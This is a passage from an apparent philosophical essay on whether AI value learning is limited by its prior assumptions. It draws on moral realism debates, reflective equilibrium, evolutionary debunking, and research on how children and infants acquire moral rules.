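Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that moral facts explain a good deal. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) describes his example of Midshipman Woodworth, who had to lead a rescue of travellers stuck in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon explains Woodworth's conduct by saying that he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also argues that strong opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America, because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

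Sturgeon also proposes a test. If a fact is irrelevant to an explanation, everything would have happened the same way without it. A handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) shows that this test has two readings. On the more natural one, we imagine that the children were not doing wrong, so they must have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat. The passer-by would then not have thought "that's wrong", so the wrongness helps explain the thought. It would not help explain the thought of an observer who hates children and condemns whatever they do, but most people's judgements vary with what they see.

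On the stricter reading, we keep the petrol, the flames and the cat's pain, and remove only the wrongness. The passer-by would still think the act wrong, which is Harman's point. Sturgeon replies that physics fails this test too. If we keep the vapour trail and the physicist's theory and remove only the proton, the physicist would still think "there goes a proton". Moral and physical facts both pass the test on the natural reading and fail it on the stricter one, so ethics has no special problem.

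This reply works for a single observation, but physicists make many, and a false theory will usually conflict with one eventually, because a theory can shape what physicists expect without determining what happens. Notes on Harman from Pomona College give the example of Ernest Rutherford, whose theory led him to expect fast particles to pass almost straight through thin metal. Some of them bounced back, which he said was almost as incredible as firing a 15-inch shell at tissue paper and being hit by it.

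A case like Room 306 can also surprise someone who holds a principle, but the surprise comes from another part of their own moral sense. People with a different upbringing may feel no surprise. The same notes quote a letter of about 1645 from a besieged English town, whose defenders tied lighted matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and drove them at the enemy. The writer calls this "recreation". He may have enjoyed the enemy's panic rather than the animals' pain, as the notes point out, but nothing he saw made him think he had misjudged the act.

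Schechter also doubts that Sturgeon's examples help a robust realist, because Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain his crimes, and calling him depraved as well adds nothing. Sturgeon would answer that being depraved consists in having such traits, much as being water consists in being H₂O, and that people discovered both. This is a form of moral naturalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, naturalists hold that people can investigate moral facts by broadly scientific methods. Harman leaves room for such a view. He points out that we can have evidence for facts about the average American, even though those facts never explain what we observe about a particular American.

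If naturalism is true, a learner could find moral facts by studying natural ones, but it would need to know which natural facts to study. Schechter mentions two candidates for what makes an act right: that it satisfies people's preferences as far as possible, or that a fully informed community would approve of it. An act can meet only one of these standards, for instance when most people want something they would condemn if they knew more. Measuring preferences and approval more accurately would not show which of the two is rightness. For that, the learner needs a bridging law, like the one it needs to infer a person's wants from their choices. Sturgeon therefore has a good answer to the claim that moral facts explain nothing, but not to the question of how a learner would discover that its bridging law was wrong.

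### Companions in guilt

The closest thing in philosophy to the triviality objection is the "companions in guilt" argument. Its defenders show that a reason for rejecting moral facts would also be a reason for rejecting something nobody is prepared to give up. Terence Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), chose the norms of reasoning. No instrument detects the fact that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, and their upbringing and psychology seem enough to explain why they accept it. If this is a reason to reject moral facts, it is also a reason to reject facts about good reasoning. But anyone who uses Harman's argument offers it as a reason to doubt moral facts, and so assumes there are reasons for belief. Cuneo concludes that facts about good reasoning exist, and that moral facts therefore do too.

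One reply is that the norms of reasoning have an outside check. An engineer who ignores evidence about loads will build bridges that fall down, while someone who enjoys burning cats may keep doing it without anything going wrong for them. Cuneo's defenders can answer that a fallen bridge shows only that a prediction was false. Concluding that the engineer should change methods requires a norm, since a gambler might conclude that the same method is now due for a success. This is correct, but an engineer who reasons like the gambler will keep building bridges that fall down. The comparison between moral norms and norms of reasoning therefore undermines the inference from "nobody can observe moral facts" to "there are none". It is a weaker objection to the ceiling argument, which depends on whether mistakes are discovered.

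A related reply is that people cannot do without norms of reasoning but could do without morality. David Enoch has argued that people cannot do without norms for action either. As Schechter explains Enoch's view, someone who is torn between two courses of action has to assume that there is an answer to what they should do, or deliberating would make no sense. Enoch thinks people are as entitled to the beliefs they need for deliberating as to those they need for explaining the world. Schechter notes that this argument supports facts about what people should do in general, and that reaching moral facts takes a further step. Even if both steps succeed, they show only that there is an answer, and a machine could be certain of that while still putting most of its prior weight on a wrong one.

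Justin Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) compares ethics with mathematics. Mathematicians accept basic axioms partly because they seem plausible and partly because they lead to results that mathematicians already accept, and people defend moral principles in the same way. But if someone asks mathematicians how they know that their axioms are the true ones, they can answer that every consistent set of axioms correctly describes some mathematical structure, so anyone who avoids contradiction will be right about something.

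Schechter describes the same move in ethics, where there would be a vast number of properties resembling wrongness and every consistent moral practice would correctly describe one of them. If a society condemned needless suffering except on Tuesdays, its members would be right about their own version of wrongness. That would not help a person decide what to do on a Tuesday, and Clarke-Doane himself stresses that such questions stay open. A machine that can cause suffering on a Tuesday has to either cause it or not, whereas a mathematician can study two rival geometries without choosing between them.

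In *Moral Knowledge*, Michael Huemer also argues for parity, but he starts from the proposal that people can normally assume things are as they seem. To the passer-by, it seems as obvious that burning the cat is wrong as that the cat is on fire. If Huemer is right, people can use their moral judgements without first proving them reliable, just as they can with eyesight. But the assumption no longer holds when there is a particular reason to distrust an appearance, so it matters how well people can check their moral judgements and whether they have reason to doubt them.

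### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

Goodman held that people justify rules of inference by the inferences they already accept, and that they also reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to give up. John Rawls applied this to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. He starts from considered judgements, the ones people make calmly and with nothing to gain from the answer. Someone who has thought about Room 306 might change "save the greater number" to "save the greater number unless that means killing someone", and then try the new principle on other cases.

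If logic has no better justification than this, ethics is no worse off for lacking an outside check. Petersen points out that people also revise ordinary beliefs in this way. Someone who sees a tiny flying elephant might doubt their eyes if they have just taken a hallucinogen, but change their beliefs about elephants if they are visiting a secret genetics laboratory. Any belief can be revised, and the aim is to remove a conflict while creating as few new ones as possible.

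However, two people can follow this method correctly and still disagree. Suppose Ann's confidence in "save the greater number" has a weight of 3 and her confidence that the doctor must spare the man in Room 306 has a weight of 5. Ben's weights are reversed. If each gives up the belief with less weight, Ann drops the principle and Ben decides that the doctor should operate. Both now have consistent views, which differ only because they started with different weights. Scientists also start with different weights, but Ann and Ben would both have seen Rutherford's particles bounce back, whatever weights they started with.

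Petersen explains why this is a particular problem for final values, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Learning requires an error signal, which in turn requires a standard for what counts as an error. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, came to value its queen more than its knights because keeping the queen usually helped it win. It could not have learned in this way that winning was worth wanting. If it had learned that from some further signal, whatever that signal measured would have been its real final value. Likewise, a value learner can revise its guesses about what people value, but not the criterion by which it judges those guesses.

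Petersen's solution is to give the machine a vague final value that it can then make more precise. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We can say that he always wanted to be happy and learned what happiness consists in. A real example is Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision-making who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. He and his wife scored the two options on ten objectives and weighted the scores. Petersen imagines a version with three objectives, and the table shows the totals of his invented scores under three sets of weights.

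| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 5, 3, 2 | Total, weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The weights determine the choice, and they cannot be derived from the scores. Petersen thinks there is still a better and a worse answer, because otherwise people would not agonise over such choices. Agonising is weak evidence, since people also agonise when two options are equally good. The Raiffas had the better idea of behaving for a week as if they had made the choice and seeing how well they slept. A week of bad sleep could have shown them that their weights were wrong. But this check also depends on the assumption that sleeping well is a sign of having chosen well.

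### Reasons to distrust the judgements

Adjusting principles to judgements makes sense only if the judgements deserve some trust. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that our moral judgements don't deserve trust because natural selection produced them. In their example, someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia learns that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, evolution is like the pill because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped them do so.

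Some of these arguments target only certain values. Philosophers have tried to debunk people's desire for retribution, their self-interest and their preference for their own species. Joshua Greene has argued that values that forbid certain acts regardless of the consequences are less justified than values that focus on consequences. If he is right, the reaction to Room 306 might deserve less weight than the principle it seemed to refute. Other arguments target all moral values at once. Dale and Saad find these the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to overturn so many beliefs.

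Critics object that debunking would undermine all our knowledge, since evolution shaped all our mental abilities. The usual response is that true beliefs about the world helped people survive. On this view, an ancestor who saw one lion go behind a bush, and then another, needed to know that one plus one is two. Clarke-Doane answers that the ancestor needed to know only that there were two lions behind the bush. This is a fact about lions, and being wrong about it would have been just as dangerous if there were no facts about numbers. Similarly, our ancestors needed to know that a cheated neighbour would hit back, and they could know this without knowing whether cheating is wrong.

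This is a good argument that mathematics and morality are equally open to debunking. But if a machine does arithmetic badly and miscounts lions, someone can find the error by counting them again. A machine that reasons badly about the morality of cheating may still predict correctly which neighbours will retaliate, so checking its predictions may not reveal the error.

Designers might hope to avoid the problem by telling a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is. Dale and Saad reply that choosing this instruction is itself a value judgement, so an argument that debunks all value judgements also debunks this one. Arguments that debunk only some value judgements are more useful to designers, because they may show which human judgements a learner should discount. But whoever decides which of these arguments succeed will rely on other moral judgements.

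Sharon Street made one of the best-known arguments against all values at once, but she directs it only against moral facts that are independent of people's attitudes. She believes that moral facts depend on those attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this view of morality with etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. If morality is like etiquette in this respect, people's judgements are not unreliable evidence about some separate fact, and they are the right thing for a machine to study.

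### Discovering values or defining them

Even if attitudes determine what is valuable, they may not determine it completely, and a procedure for learning values then has to fill in the rest. Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* compares the question of whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. In that match, Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal.

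We may never find out whether the teapot exists, but there is an answer, because a probe sent to any given place would have either found a teapot there or not. The football match is different because we already know everything relevant. Argentina won according to the referee and the official record, while England supporters can say that Argentina broke the rules. More information would not settle who "really" won, since that depends on what we mean by winning.

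Researchers often write as if a person has a true reward R and their procedure P estimates it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases researchers have only the procedure, and that P defines the person's values instead of discovering them. Researchers who believe in R will respond to a strange result by trying to make P converge on R, when they would do better to ask whether P is a good definition. He thinks talk of R is misleading even if moral realism is true, because nobody has defined R satisfactorily, and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

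The advice is sound, but "true reward" can mean two things. It can mean whether the person in the canteen enjoys cake, which is probably more like the teapot, because a person either enjoys cake or doesn't. It can also mean whether the person's values favour cake, given that they enjoy it and wish they didn't, which is more like the match. We can use a single procedure both to discover whether they enjoy cake and to define how much their wish should count.

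*The Specification Trap* contains a similar mixture, but it is harder to see. The paper argues that data about people cannot settle what a machine ought to do because, as Hume observed, purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Someone who ranks answer A above answer B may be expressing a deep commitment or a whim, following the crowd, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the AI's future answers. The paper concludes that no amount of behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity.

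But most of this ambiguity is about psychology. Whether someone misunderstood the options is a matter of fact, and a follow-up question might reveal it. Hume's gap arises afterwards, when we know why the person preferred A and still have to decide whether a machine should act on that preference. Failing to separate the two makes the problem look more hopeless than it is. Predictions also need an extra premise, because, as Hume showed, past observations do not entail anything about the future. But a forecast can be checked against tomorrow's weather, whereas nothing need ever contradict a premise about what ought to be.

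The paper also considers whether moral realism would help. If there are objective moral facts, designers are estimating something real, and the paper leaves open how hard that would be. But realists disagree about what the facts are, and designers would need a way to tell whether their system had found them or only learned the biases in its data. Another approach is to build in a procedure for working out moral truths, as constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard might recommend. But rival constructivists favour different procedures, and the paper argues that designers cannot use behavioural data to choose between them.

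### What a wrong prior would be wrong about

The claim that there are no moral facts, which looked like the strongest support for the ceiling argument, makes the argument's conclusion meaningless unless "well aligned" can be defined without such facts. If no hypothesis about values is true, no prior can give the true one too little weight, so no prior can be misspecified and a learner has nothing to fall short of. If one is true, the learner's difficulty is poor evidence, as in the teapot example.

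One option is to measure a value learner's error by how far it departs from what people would themselves conclude after calm and informed reflection. Even someone who denies moral facts can accept this standard. Harman describes a moderate form of that denial, on which moral statements express feelings or give instructions, as "Alas!" and "Close the door!" do. Even on this view, a machine can be right or wrong about which feelings people have and which instructions they would give.

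This gives "misspecified" a meaning again, but it may not give a single answer. Someone who considers Room 306 before the emergency room might settle on a different principle from someone who considers them in the opposite order. If every reasonable route leads to the same conclusion, there is something to discover, as with the teapot. If not, someone has to choose a route, as football authorities had to decide whose ruling counts. It seems likely that almost every route leads to the conclusion that children should not burn cats, and that far fewer lead to the same answer about how many cats' lives are worth one human life. A prior can be plainly wrong about burning cats but only disputable about how to weigh their lives against ours.

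The standard must also be fixed in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines that an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, people could say in hindsight that it had been misaligned all along. Großmann objects that if a bad outcome is enough to prove misalignment, no test could ever show that a system was aligned. A defender of the ceiling argument must likewise say, before the machine acts, whose reflection counts and under what conditions. A target fixed in advance may still contain mistakes, so people would need a way to revise it and an agreed rule for when a revision is legitimate.

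Another way out is to give up the target and rely on a fair procedure. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), start from the assumption that there is no common scale on which to compare two people's satisfaction. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last biscuit. Each estimates how much is at stake for Alice compared with Bob:

ratio = (Alice's best outcome − Alice's worst) / (Bob's best outcome − Bob's worst).

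Alice and Bob each estimate the ratio of her stake in a biscuit to his. Alice's estimate is 2 and Bob's is 0.5. They take turns moving towards each other until they agree. If the final ratio is above 1, more is at stake for Alice, so she gets the biscuit, and if it is below 1, Bob does. They meet at 1 if Alice halves her estimate and Bob doubles his, but they might meet at 1.5 if Bob gives way more readily. There is no true ratio, so neither answer is a mistake, and the one they reach is a convention that could have been different.

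In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change over time should decide using a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. Suppose someone must choose between a year of cake and a year of salad at the canteen. Their past, present and future selves score cake 3, 9 and 2, and salad 5, 4 and 8. With equal weights, salad wins by 5.7 to 4.7. With weights of 20%, 70% and 10%, cake wins by 7.1 to 4.6. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves who made sacrifices for the present one, and to future selves who will share more of its beliefs and hopes, but he leaves the exact weights to the person.

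Both proposals show how people can reach decisions without a correct answer to aim for, but both still depend on a starting point. In the first, a stubborn Alice will get more biscuits, and in the second, the weights can reverse the decision. The first proposal also considers only the people who take part, so two thieves could use it to divide what they stole. If we call these results unfair, we are judging the procedure by a standard it did not supply. Großmann makes the same objection to aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but thinks it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

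A defender of the ceiling argument would say that the weights, the starting estimates and the list of participants now play the role of the prior, and that they can be unfair just as a prior can be misspecified. More data about Alice and Bob would not show how stubborn either is entitled to be. An objector can answer that people often improve procedures without knowing the correct result. Football referees now have video replays, and nobody had to establish who should have won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England to see that replays would help. But people could see this because players and supporters already agreed that a goal scored by hand should not count.

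## What the way people acquire values shows

The objector thinks children learn values in much the same way as they learn football. They play games in which somebody shouts "handball", and they grow up agreeing that a goal scored by hand should not count. A child hears a limited number of instructions and scoldings, starts with biases that nobody chose, and has no list of correct ethical answers to check against. Most children still come to share the values of the people around them. Since a child depends on a prior as much as any machine does, the objector concludes that this dependence does not prevent a learner from acquiring values.

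Children acquire values without anybody first writing down the right assumptions for them, so this can't be a requirement for all learners. The comparison with children doesn't show whether their assumptions suit the task unusually well, or settle what it means to say that they succeed.

### Why people read each other so well

The planner and reward theorem applies to people too, so nobody can work out what a friend wants from the friend's behaviour alone. People usually succeed because they also rely on similar assumptions, which Armstrong credited to evolution in the clickbait example. When a toddler cries over a burst balloon, his grandmother assumes that he wanted the balloon, not that he enjoys crying. She is right because his mind works much as hers did at his age. A machine watching the same scene would have to get that assumption from its designers or its training.

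If Armstrong is right, human success shows how much a good prior can achieve, so it isn't evidence that the prior matters little. People overlook their own assumptions because everyone they meet shares them.

### The magician's card

Another reply is that the comparison is circular. In one forum exchange, an optimist argued that the brain's innate reward system reliably produces the values it aims for, and that this is encouraging for alignment. A critic asked how anyone knows what the reward system aims for. People's behavior is the only evidence of the target and is also the evidence of the result, so the two are bound to match. The critic compared this to a magician who looks at the card someone has picked and announces that it is exactly the one he wanted them to pick.

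The optimist answered that brain research and machine learning also provide evidence, so the target and the result don't come from a single source. This is the right kind of answer, but it works only if researchers can identify an innate target without looking at the adult values it is supposed to explain.

The circularity affects claims about the whole species more than claims about one child. When a girl grows up in Seoul, her neighbours' values existed before she did, so she could fail to acquire them, and a few children do turn out indifferent to everything their neighbours value. But she also shares her neighbours' human nature, so Armstrong's explanation predicts that she will acquire their values. What her success implies for a machine depends on how much she learned and how much was innate.

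### How scoldings can favour a narrow rule

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children learn moral rules largely by statistical inference. His central idea, which he calls the size principle, is that among nested hypotheses that fit the data, the smallest is the most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains it with a game. A friend owns dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one in secret, and rolls it twelve times. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the ten-sided die would be very unlikely to. If she has one die of each size, there is an 83% probability that she picked the six-sided die, which is about 460 times as probable as the ten-sided one.

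Moral rules can nest in the same way. Suppose a family keeps its cat indoors. A narrow rule forbids the daughter to let the cat out. A wide rule also forbids her to walk past a door that somebody else left open. Suppose that under the wide rule half her offences would be of each kind, and that her parents have scolded her four times, always for opening the door herself. The narrow rule makes that certain, while the wide rule gives it a chance of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. In general, if the narrow rule covers a share s of the wide rule's offences, then after n such scoldings

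odds of narrow to wide = starting odds × (1/s)ⁿ.

A girl who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the wide rule would favour the narrow one by 16 to 9 after four scoldings and by 64 to 9 after six. One scolding for ignoring an open door would then eliminate the narrow rule. The data can therefore correct a poor starting guess in either direction, as they did for the chance of cake in the canteen.

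Nichols, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle also plays a part in learning words. A child who hears "dalmatian" three times, always about a spotted dog, does not conclude that it means any dog. This supports the objector because it suggests that children learn morality with the same tools they use to learn words.

But the calculation assumes that the parents would scold for both kinds of offence. If they never notice when the girl walks past an open door, they will scold her only for opening doors, whichever rule they have in mind. The scoldings would then leave the odds unchanged. She needs an assumption about how her parents choose what to correct, much as a machine needs one about what its evaluators notice.

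Explaining one experimental result also takes more than the size principle. In the cat example, one scolding moves the odds only from even to 2 to 1. Yet participants in a study by Nichols's team inferred from a single violation, in which someone caused an outcome on purpose, that the rule covered causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen. One explanation is an innate bias towards rules about what people do. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest instead that people learn the bias from earlier rules. They call it an overhypothesis, a term from Goodman. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each will guess the contents of the next bag from one marble. Similarly, someone who knows many rules about what people do will expect the next rule to be of that kind.

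If Ayars and Nichols are right, a learner can acquire part of what looks like its prior, which weakens the idea of a fixed ceiling. The single-violation result can't establish this, though, because people who already know many rules would behave the same way whether their bias was innate or learned. Learning the expectation about marbles also requires some earlier prior, since a learner who never considered that bags might differ in colour could not form it.

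May accepts much of Nichols's account but thinks it leaves out a good deal. Parents tell children not to lie and seldom list the exceptions. Children learn that white lies are an exception partly from consequences, because nobody punishes them for a kind lie and being told one hurts them little. A limit that matters more for the ceiling argument is that the child's evidence is mostly what parents and society treat as a violation, which, May notes, "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". The size principle helps the girl work out her parents' rule about the cat, but not whether the rule is fair to the cat.

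### A grammar of morals

Nichols was arguing against philosophers such as John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Gilbert Harman, whose example of the burning cat appeared earlier. They model their view on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they already know some of its principles. They argue that children likewise have innate principles for judging actions, because children draw moral distinctions that nobody taught them. This view is called the universal moral grammar hypothesis.

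One of these is the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it. A boy may make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he may set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. Many people judge the first act more harshly. Nichols thinks a child could learn this distinction too. People also foresee the harm they intend in this way, so a rule against intended harm forbids only some of what a rule against foreseen harm forbids. The size principle therefore favours the narrower rule until someone scolds the child for a side effect.

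The two camps also disagree about actions that no rule mentions. If a mother forbids her son to play in the living room, he has to decide whether he may play in the hallway. He could assume that anything not forbidden is allowed, or that anything not allowed is forbidden. Her instruction fits both assumptions, so he needs a further principle. Mikhail considers the principle innate. Nichols replies that a child can infer it from how people teach. A mother who lists only forbidden rooms probably expects her son to treat the others as allowed, since otherwise she would have listed the permitted ones.

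A nativist can answer that Nichols has shown how children could learn such principles, while the nativist claim is that they probably don't. Nativists also object that he makes the task look too easy. Ordinary people recognise self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistakes as excuses or justifications, and they think there is a duty to rescue and a duty not to take unreasonable risks. May makes the related point that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner with a strong preference for narrow rules about actions needs a lot of evidence to learn these exceptions and duties.

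Both camps agree that children need a prior but disagree about whether it is specific to morality. If Nichols is right, a good general learner could acquire human moral rules from the kind of evidence children get, and the triviality objection would be largely correct about rules. If Mikhail is right, designers would have to supply some moral content or find another source for it. May suggests that AI could provide a test, because a machine that failed to learn the rules from a child's evidence would count against Nichols.

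### Infants who watch helpers

If part of morality is innate, it might show before children can understand instructions. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reports the most influential experiment of this kind. Infants of six and ten months watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. One character then pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. Offered both, nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The researchers took this as support for the view that evaluating others is a biological adaptation.

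Damian Scarf and colleagues objected in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that the helping and hindering scenes also differed in ways unrelated to helping, such as the climber's bounce at the top of the hill. They could easily shift infants' choices by changing such features. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the preference for helpers depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal, as one would expect if infants need to see what the climber is trying to do.

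The results of attempts to repeat the finding have varied widely. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animated videos from Hamlin's laboratory and sent her recordings of their pilot sessions for advice. They found no preference, although her laboratory had found that 23 of 32 infants chose the helper with the same videos. The largest attempt, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), was a coordinated study on five continents. Infants' choices did not differ from chance in the helping and hindering scene, or in a comparison scene where the characters pushed an inanimate object.

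*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pools 181 results from published and unpublished studies of helping, comforting and fairness, and still finds a moderate preference for the kinder character. In a newer experiment, reported in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a puppet that returned a dropped ball and another that ran off with it, and measured how long the infants looked at each.

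| Study | Infants | Share favouring the helper or kinder character |
|---|---|---|
| *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* | 28, aged 6 or 10 months | 93% |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 32, aged 14 to 16 months | 50% |
| Lucca and colleagues | 567 in 37 laboratories, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months | 49% |
| *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* | 4,036 from many studies, aged up to 32 months | 64% |
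| Woo and colleagues | 24, aged 11 months | 92% (looked longer) |

Chance could explain Schlingloff and colleagues' result. If 64% of all infants favour helpers, a study of 32 will find 16 or fewer who do about 7% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a study with hundreds of infants. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped organise the large study, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it is hard to tell whether infants lack the preference, the hill scene fails to reveal it, or something else, such as the pandemic, interfered.

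The pooled figure is also uncertain. Larger studies found smaller effects, and an earlier analysis, *Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018), found signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished. The updated analysis found no such signs. It seems most likely that infants have a weak preference that shows in some scenes and not in others.

Even a weak preference seems to need very clear evidence. In another experiment, Woo and colleagues had one puppet behave the same way four times and then do the opposite once. Infants spent 54% of their looking time on the kinder puppet, which was not reliably above half, and only 27 of 48 looked at it longer. They also showed no reliable preference when the inconsistent act came first.

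Preferring helpers is also different from having a moral value, because even a perfectly selfish animal would do well to stay near individuals who help others. The 2007 paper notes that all social animals benefit from knowing who may help or harm them. If infants do prefer helpers, this could give them a start in learning who is kind, but they would still need some reason to be kind themselves.

### What twins can show

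Twin studies measure how far genes explain the differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary from person to person. If a trait is more alike in identical twins, genes are a likely reason, and a rough estimate of heritability is

2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins).

*Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* reports results from a game in which players decide how far to trust a stranger with money. Among American twins, the correlations were 0.13 for identical pairs and 0.07 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a rough heritability estimate of 12%. The researchers estimated 10% for the American twins and 20% for Swedish twins.

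Questionnaires suggest much larger genetic effects. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, asked the mothers of 514 pairs of South Korean twins, aged two to nine, how helpful and considerate their children were. Genes accounted for 55% of the variation and unshared experiences for 45%. Shared family environment had no statistically significant effect. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* cites parents' reports that attribute 60 to 69% of the variation to genes at age seven, but also an experiment with children aged seven to nine that found no significant effect of genes or shared environment. The paper suggests the results may differ because parents see their children in many situations and an experiment covers only one.

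Heritability is about differences between people, so the objector would be wrong to read the high figures as evidence that genes contain most of morality, or the low ones as evidence that they contain little. Almost everyone has two ears because of their genes, but the heritability of having two ears is close to zero, since most people with only one lost the other in an accident. Similarly, if every child had an innate horror of burning cats, twin studies would not detect it. The assumptions that Armstrong describes are shared in the same way, so the twin results provide little evidence about them.

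The finding that family environment has a weak effect is limited in a similar way. The Korean families differed in strictness and income, but presumably nearly all of them told their children not to hit each other. A twin study can show that the differences between those homes mattered little. To find out what the shared lessons contributed, researchers would have to compare those homes with homes where nobody taught them.

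### Simple rewards or social drives

Alignment researchers draw different lessons from human development. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that people start with simple rewards and a general ability to learn, and develop their values through experience. When a baby drinks juice, his tongue detects sugar and he gets a reward. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led him to reach for the cup, and after many cups he has a small piece of motivation, or "shard", that becomes active when juice is near. On this theory, adult values are collections of shards, including some about friends and promises. Turner argues that genes could hardly specify such values directly, because they can't locate a concept like fairness in a brain that has not yet learned it.

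Shard theory appeals to the objector because it suggests that the human prior is simple. If sugar, warmth and company are enough to start a child off, designers might need to supply only a short list of rewards. But the theory also implies that different rewards and experiences would produce different values, so it can still be hard to know which rewards belong on the list.

Byrnes thinks the list must include social drives in particular. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people also feel some urge to fit in with Ahmed or look down on him. Byrnes concludes that observing other people's values doesn't by itself lead anyone to adopt them. An agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations has no reason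 to cooperate in the other 5% unless it cares about cooperating for its own sake.

Byrnes supports this with the example of psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others but only made them better at faking it. This comparison is more informative than most because psychopaths grow up among the same people as everyone else and can understand what those people want. If he is right about what happened, the same lessons lead to different values when innate drives differ. But he gives no numbers, and psychopaths may also differ from other people in how they learn.

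Byrnes estimates that the genome builds compassion and a wish to follow norms into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are. A hundred lines of forty characters each contain 32,000 bits, and even if compression removed nine tenths of that, more than 3,000 would remain. Although a program of that length is easy to store, it is practically impossible to find by guessing. Designers would need evidence about which lines work, which is partly why Byrnes studies human social drives.

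Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about one part of the comparison. Natural selection shaped human drives, and those drives then shaped what people want, so there were two chances for the result to drift. Byrnes thinks brains learn mainly from rewards, and he expects the programmers of a future AI that learns the same way to write its drives themselves. That would remove the first chance for drift, though the programmers would still have to know which drives to write.

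### Whether parents understand their children's biases

Participants in an exchange about AI "childhoods" discussed whether parents need to understand their children's inductive biases to pass on their values. One thought that this understanding has very little to do with why children grow up to share their parents' values. He suggested that a father could pass on his values without it, by giving his son half his genes and raising him in a home like his own.

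Turner disagreed, saying that understanding a child's biases doesn't feel like having a theory. A mother sees her son scowl as he agrees to clean his room, and she predicts that he will do it while she offers snacks and stop when she can no longer reward or punish him. She uses her knowledge of people to predict how the lesson will generalise, without needing a brain scan. Turner also guessed that an unscrupulous person with a hidden device that stimulated the brain's reward centres could make someone care about a race of baby-eating aliens within a week.

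The other participant replied that children acquire values when nobody is trying to teach them. For example, they copy adults who aren't attending to them, see the world differently if they have always had enough to eat, and take up sports because their parents play. He granted that deliberate teaching has some effect, guessing that if parents were paid to make their children love the piano, about 35% of the children might, compared with 3% otherwise. Turner accepted that deliberate parenting was probably not the main factor, but added that designers control an AI's reward system, while parents cannot control a child's.

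The numbers are guesses, but the sceptic's examples are convincing. They also make the human comparison less reassuring for designers. Parents can get by with little understanding because their children inherit a suitable prior and pick up most of the data unprompted. As Turner points out, designers have a kind of control that parents lack, so they have to make choices that parents never face, such as whether the learner can feel shame.

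### Values that pass through few channels

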